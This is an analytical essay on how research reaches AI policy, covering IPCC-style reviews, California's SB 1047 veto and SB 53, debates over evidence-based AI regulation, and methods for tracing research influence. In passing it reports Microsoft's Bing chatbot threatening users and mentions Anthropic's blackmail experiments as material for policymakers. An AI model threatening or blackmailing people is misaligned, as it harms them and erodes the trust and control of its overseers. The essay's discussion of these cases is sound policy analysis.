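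Reviews of AI research also differ from climate reviews in the data available to them. Any competent group can recalculate the temperature trend from public records, but reviewers of AI research can assess only what companies and others choose to release. If that selection is biased, even a careful synthesis will repeat the bias, and do so with more authority than any single study had.

The IPCC also has a step that no AI report has copied. Governments approve each report's Summary for Policymakers line by line before it comes out, and the scientists can veto any change that misstates the evidence, as Bommasani describes. The process is slow, and diplomats have good reason to press for softer wording. But a government that has approved each sentence cannot easily dismiss the science later, and negotiators are not supposed to reopen it. No government has approved the International AI Safety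 Report in this way, and it carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

The UN could have given governments more influence over its AI panel's reports, as the IPCC does for climate. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and change its wording by a two-thirds majority for each amendment. This would have let governments rewrite a finding over the scientists' objections, which the IPCC does not allow. The UN was right not to adopt the proposal, though its panel will have to win governments' attention in some other way.

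Assessments that seek agreement can also leave out the worst cases. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but it left out any faster flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists did not understand it well enough to estimate it. The range was defensible, but readers who missed the caveat would have thought the upper figure was close to the worst case. Bommasani acknowledges this criticism and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. For such risks, reporting each side's view is safer than looking for a sentence everyone can accept.

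### Do the gaps reach researchers?

A synthesis can identify gaps in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues list these gaps in each section to guide future research. On the pace of progress, they find that researchers cannot predict when a capability will appear, know little about what might slow development, and have minimal evidence on how AI speeds up its own improvement. The UN panel's report also has a section on gaps and next steps, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

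There is less evidence that anyone acts on these lists. The 2026 edition included new OECD scenarios and FRI forecasts, but in his foreword Bengio explains them as a way to help policymakers understand the range of outcomes and doesn't connect them to a gap in the first edition. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI now does, which bear directly on the third gap, but the companies may well have done so without thinking of the report.

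Researchers who met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research wrote that their list, the Singapore Consensus, builds on the International AI Safety Report. This links the report to a research agenda, but showing that it changed research would require a grant or study that someone started because of the list, and no such case is publicly documented. The UK AI Security Institute seems the most likely place to find one, since it helps run the report's secretariat and also funds outside research.

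In December 2015, the governments negotiating the Paris Agreement asked the IPCC for a special report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Most existing simulations compared very different levels of emissions, so scientists could not easily use them to separate the effects of 1.5°C from those of 2°C. An international group led by Dann Mitchell therefore designed a new set of simulations, called HAPPI, to make that comparison in time for the report, which came out in October 2018.

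HAPPI worked because governments asked a precise question with a deadline, and because the modellers already had the tools and didn't need a company's permission. The process still took almost three years, which is too long for most questions about AI capabilities. The UN panel's thematic briefs could serve the same purpose faster if governments asked for one well in advance and funders paid for the missing studies. At less cost, each new edition of the International AI Safety Report could also list the gaps from the previous one and name any study or grant that has since addressed them.

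## Does research built around policy questions lead to better policy?

A minister can receive a sound, timely answer about benefits caseworkers and still make the decision she would have made without it. Some critics say that asking for research can even make policy worse, because it gives officials a respectable reason to delay.

### Does asking for evidence delay action?

In September 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science." In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe the veto as part of a broad movement of politicians, academics and investors who want strong evidence before governments adopt strict rules. They agree that evidence is indispensable,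 but argue that the evidence available at any moment is a biased sample, so a government that waits for strong evidence will neglect some risks.

One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure. Developers can train a model not to insult an ethnic group and easily check that the training worked, but the model may still describe members of that group in subtly different terms, which is harder to detect. And a good safety record cannot rule out a first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986.

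Industries have also used calls for evidence to delay regulation, notably over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Casper and colleagues quote three anonymous calls for more evidence and invite readers to guess the subjects. One comes from 1965 testimony on tobacco, one from a 1990 paper on the climate, and one from a letter opposing the Californian bill. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but the similarity is weak evidence of stalling, since someone with a good reason to wait would use much the same words.

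Their better argument distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance may justify postponing the ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label supplies missing information.

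Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules and institutions that would produce evidence about AI. For example, developers would have to register their most advanced models, report incidents and let outsiders assess the risks. Courts could also compare one developer's safety paperwork with another's. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since passed laws that cover some of the others.

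One article they criticised, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Bommasani and a slightly larger group replied in July 2025 and accepted much of the criticism. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty, and wanted governments to speed up the production of evidence. Their proposals included testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers.

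Bommasani had also helped to lead the writing of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. The report counts modelling as evidence alongside observed harm. This is an important concession, because opponents of the vetoed bill had objected that nobody had observed the harms it was meant to prevent.

The two camps therefore agree on most of what a government should do now. They differ more over what evidence it should ask for before going further. Bommasani's group would focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues point out that any forecast of marginal risk is partly speculative, so an opponent could always call it inadequate. Bommasani's group also warns against relying entirely on training computation to decide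 which developers have duties. Casper and colleagues accept using it to decide who must register, because the worst outcome of that requirement is some unnecessary paperwork.

I think Casper and colleagues are right about disclosure but make process rules sound safer than they are. Officials can collect reports for years instead of making a decision. A demand for more evidence is much easier to defend when the person making it has said what result would be enough, and no government had said that before the biology trial. Bommasani's group suggests agreeing in advance which evidence would lead to which response. People who disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear could then still agree on what to do if it does.

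### Is research the bottleneck?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on the risks of AI. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he argues that governments already know enough to act and that the people in charge mostly don't believe there is a serious problem. He warns readers to discount his view because his organisation does the kind of work he recommends.

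Segerie's strongest evidence is that companies and governments leave known precautions unused. He says no country requires firms that make DNA to order to check for dangerous sequences, though experts have recommended this for years. The group SaferAI scored AI companies on how well they manage risk, and the highest score was 35%. A company that copied every rival's best practice would have scored 59%.

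Segerie also thinks officials hear from the wrong people. Senior European Commission staff held 97 meetings on AI in 2023: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Based on two years of meetings, he guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

His essay also relies on a claim that US AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The figure comes from a count Jason Green-Lowe made in 2025, when he ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that was about to run out of money. He counted staff at the organisations he knew of, using their websites and some LinkedIn profiles, and sorted them mainly by job title. He classed "researcher," "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research, and "government relations" and "communications" as advocacy. He divided managers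 and support staff according to what their organisation did. In total, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates.

Green-Lowe left out technical safety researchers, so his ratio describes AI governance work in the United States, not AI safety as a whole. He also left out government employees and most professors. He did not publish his list, though he offered to show it to some people on request, so most readers would have to rebuild it to check the figure. The table shows how the ratio changes with different choices. Green-Lowe himself proposed the allowance for part-time advocacy, and the last row is an invented case.

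| Choice | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add his own group's 10 staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Allow for researchers who advocate part-time | 180 | 65 | 2.8 |
| Reclassify one researcher in five as an advocate | 162 | 96.25 | 1.7 |

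The weakest part of the method is its reliance on job titles, because a fellow at a Washington think tank may both write papers and explain them to Senate staff. Researchers probably did outnumber advocates in 2025, but the evidence doesn't support a ratio as precise as "about three to one", and the number of advocates may have changed a good deal since.

Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show that the field needs more advocates. Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters, arguing that one surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive but five surveyors can do little for one carpenter. The comparison works only if research affects policy solely through advocates. Officials sometimes use research directly, as the European Commission did when it recruited experts to advise on measuring training computation.

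An experiment in Brazil offers some support for Segerie. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini (2021) invited randomly chosen mayors and other local officials to a short session on research into tax reminders, which had found that a letter makes people more likely to pay. Their towns were later about ten percentage points more likely to send such letters. The research already existed, and some officials only needed to hear about it. But tax letters are cheap and provoke little opposition, whereas a rule on AI may cost a powerful company a lot of money.

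Segerie's own work also depends on research. He uses Anthropic's blackmail experiments in all his presentations to policymakers, and he wants more studies that demonstrate dangers or test which arguments persuade officials. One reader objected that today's precautions might not work on future systems that keep learning after release. Segerie replied that people would find out by applying them.

The shortage varies by decision. Governments could require DNA screening using existing methods, so the obvious obstacle is political will. The obstacle to verifying an international agreement on AI is less clear. Segerie thinks basic methods are good enough to start with, but most of the promising technologies that IFP examined had no working prototype.

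### Who chooses the questions?

AI companies pay for much of the research on their own products. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, whose work Casper and colleagues cite, found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Abeba Birhane and her colleagues read 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found that the papers' stated values were overwhelmingly about how well systems perform and seldom about users' rights. Neither finding shows that a company dictated a result, but a researcher who hopes for a grant or a job can avoid certain questions without anyone knowing.

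Readers also need to know who has an interest in the answer. Bommasani's 2024 article had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that it did not mention, and one was Meta's vice president for AI research. His group's 2025 answer lists its authors' commercial positions.

Companies might also overwhelm officials with technical material, which legal scholars call information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

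These figures make it less likely that businesses gain influence by supplying more evidence in their comments. However, Tran and colleagues excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put its own research. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, including private meetings. Tran and colleagues suggest that a business that calls for evidence-based policy but supplies little evidence may be trying to delay regulation. The business may instead see a consultation as a place to state its position.

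Philanthropies are the main private alternative to company money, and they have their own priorities. Open Philanthropy, for example, was particularly concerned about extreme risks. Other organisations that try to influence AI policy appear to have different concerns. Segerie's team searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found that about 34% contained the word "cyber," 2% mentioned biological risks and 1% mentioned superintelligence.

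The results of that search depended heavily on the exact words used. Only one submission contained "takeover," but a reader who used an AI model to look for any discussion of losing control of AI found 108, or 7%. Segerie then reread the most likely submissions and found about nine that discussed extinction or something comparable. If those risks are real, philanthropists are paying for work that hardly anyone else would support. But a minister who reads the research can't easily tell how much of its emphasis comes from the evidence rather than the donor.

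Governments may commission research to support a decision they have already taken. The criminologist Alex Stevens spent six months in a British government policy team and reported in 2011 that officials favoured evidence that helped them tell a persuasive story. Politicians also choose sources that share their politics. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) analysed about two million policy documents from 1998 to 2021 and found that congressional committees drew more on left-leaning think tanks when Democrats were in control and more on right-leaning ones when Republicans were.

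Kim and colleagues also found that think-tank documents citing scientific research were less confined to one political side, especially when the research was influential. Science may give political opponents something to share, or less partisan writers may cite more science. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

Newsom's report on AI is an ambiguous case. He asked for it after vetoing the bill, and Fei-Fei Li, one of the three people he chose to lead it, had publicly opposed the bill. A sceptic could fairly suspect that he wanted the report to justify his veto. But it supported several kinds of rules that the bill had contained.

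### Does serving current policy narrow the field?

Green-Lowe ranks research by its distance from a decision. Drafting a bill is close, commenting on someone else's proposal is further away, and general theory is further still. He wants researchers to work closer to decisions. If they all did, few would be left to study problems that no politician has noticed.

There is good evidence that freedom helps scientists make discoveries. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for years at a time and tolerates early failure. These biologists produced many more highly cited papers than similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants, though they also produced more flops. Researchers who have to answer a minister's question within a few months can't take such risks.

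Policy may also depend on research that wasn't done for policymakers. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University popularised the formula that regulators now use to estimate training computation, while studying how language models improve with size. No law used a compute threshold then. If funders had supported only work on existing AI laws, regulators might have had to develop the method themselves.

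Practical questions can also lead to general knowledge. Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation, which helped found microbiology, began partly with a manufacturer whose beetroot alcohol kept spoiling. Project Vela paid for about 120 standard seismographs around the world to monitor nuclear tests. In the late 1960s, their records also helped seismologists establish that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates.

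The label "applied" is a poor predictor of what a project will produce. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) examined nearly three decades of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. About 30% of the grants led to articles that patents later cited, and basic and applied grants did not differ systematically in how likely they were to do so.

The seismographs were useful to science because they measured something general and because people outside the programme could use the data. Some policy-minded AI work has the same advantage. Epoch AI's public records of training runs, for example, can help people answer questions that its staff never considered. The European expert pool's advice on which computation to count is tied more closely to one rule. Governments need both kinds of work, but a funder worried about narrowing the field could favour studies whose data or tools would still be useful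 if the law changed.

### What would show that research changed a decision?

The cheapest method is to count citations in policy documents. Overton, a database launched in 2019, makes this possible on a large scale. Szomszor and Adie (2022) compared its records with what British researchers told their funders and with expert reviews of research impact. They concluded that the database could support this kind of analysis in some fields, including health, economics, social care and the environment, but they did not name AI. Adie works for Overton.

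According to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), only 4.7% of the government documents in Overton cite any scholarly work, compared with 31.0% of think tank documents. Research can still reach officials indirectly, which a count of direct citations would miss. Kim and colleagues found that when American government bodies cite a policy document that draws on science, that document most often comes from a think tank.

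Citations can also suggest influence that never happened. Love, whose work Tran and colleagues describe, examined 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments to reject them, which helps show a court that they considered the objections.

Counting sources doesn't measure their quality either. In the AI comments, 42% of citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) found that academics increasingly cite them too, with the share of American journal articles on AI and policy that cite a preprint rising from under 3% in 2015 to nearly 38% in 2024. Because the field moves so fast, preprints may be the only current evidence, but regulators have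 to judge them without a reviewer's help.

Interviews can reveal influence that leaves no written trace, such as a phone call that changed how an official saw a problem. But people forget, and officials like to appear open to evidence. Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former regulators from the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Love's count is a reason to check such statements against what agencies changed.

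A third method starts with the decision and works backwards. An investigator compares successive drafts of the policy, finds out who proposed each change and when, and asks whether the change would have happened without the research. This is slow work, and the crucial conversation may have left no record. Several groups may also have pressed for the same change, and each can then sincerely claim the credit. Investigators also tend to trace successes, so they rarely learn how often similar research had no effect.

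California's SB 53 is probably the best AI case for this method, because the drafts and the report are public. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill early in 2025, and it soon included whistleblower protections. The final version of Bommasani and colleagues' report came out in June. In July, Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and said he was following the report. Newsom signed the law in September, a year after his veto.

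The timing and Wiener's statement are good evidence that the report affected the bill. The report is less likely to have given legislators new ideas, since the vetoed bill had also covered safety plans, incidents and whistleblowers. More plausibly, it showed Wiener which parts Newsom could accept, and gave Newsom a reason to accept them. Legislators also left out some of its advice, since the report favoured assessment by outsiders but the law does not require independent audits. The law is too new for anyone to know whether the report's influence made policy better.

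Experiments give the clearest evidence, but they suit only small, repeated decisions. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run to improve their letters and other messages to residents. The cities had taken part in the research and owned the results, yet they later adopted the tested messages from only 27% of the trials. The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Cities adopted the messages in 67% of trials that revised an existing message, but in only 12% of trials that created a new one.

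This fits the use of AI research in Europe, where the experts on training computation helped officials apply an existing rule. The minister who wants to know about caseworkers has no retraining scheme to adjust, so she may find even a good answer harder to use.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI policy. One would be possible for routine decisions, such as which AI system a government office buys. The General Services Administration, which already has an agreement with the American testing centre, could send new test results to a random half of the offices about to choose a system. It could then compare what the two halves bought and how well the systems worked a year later.
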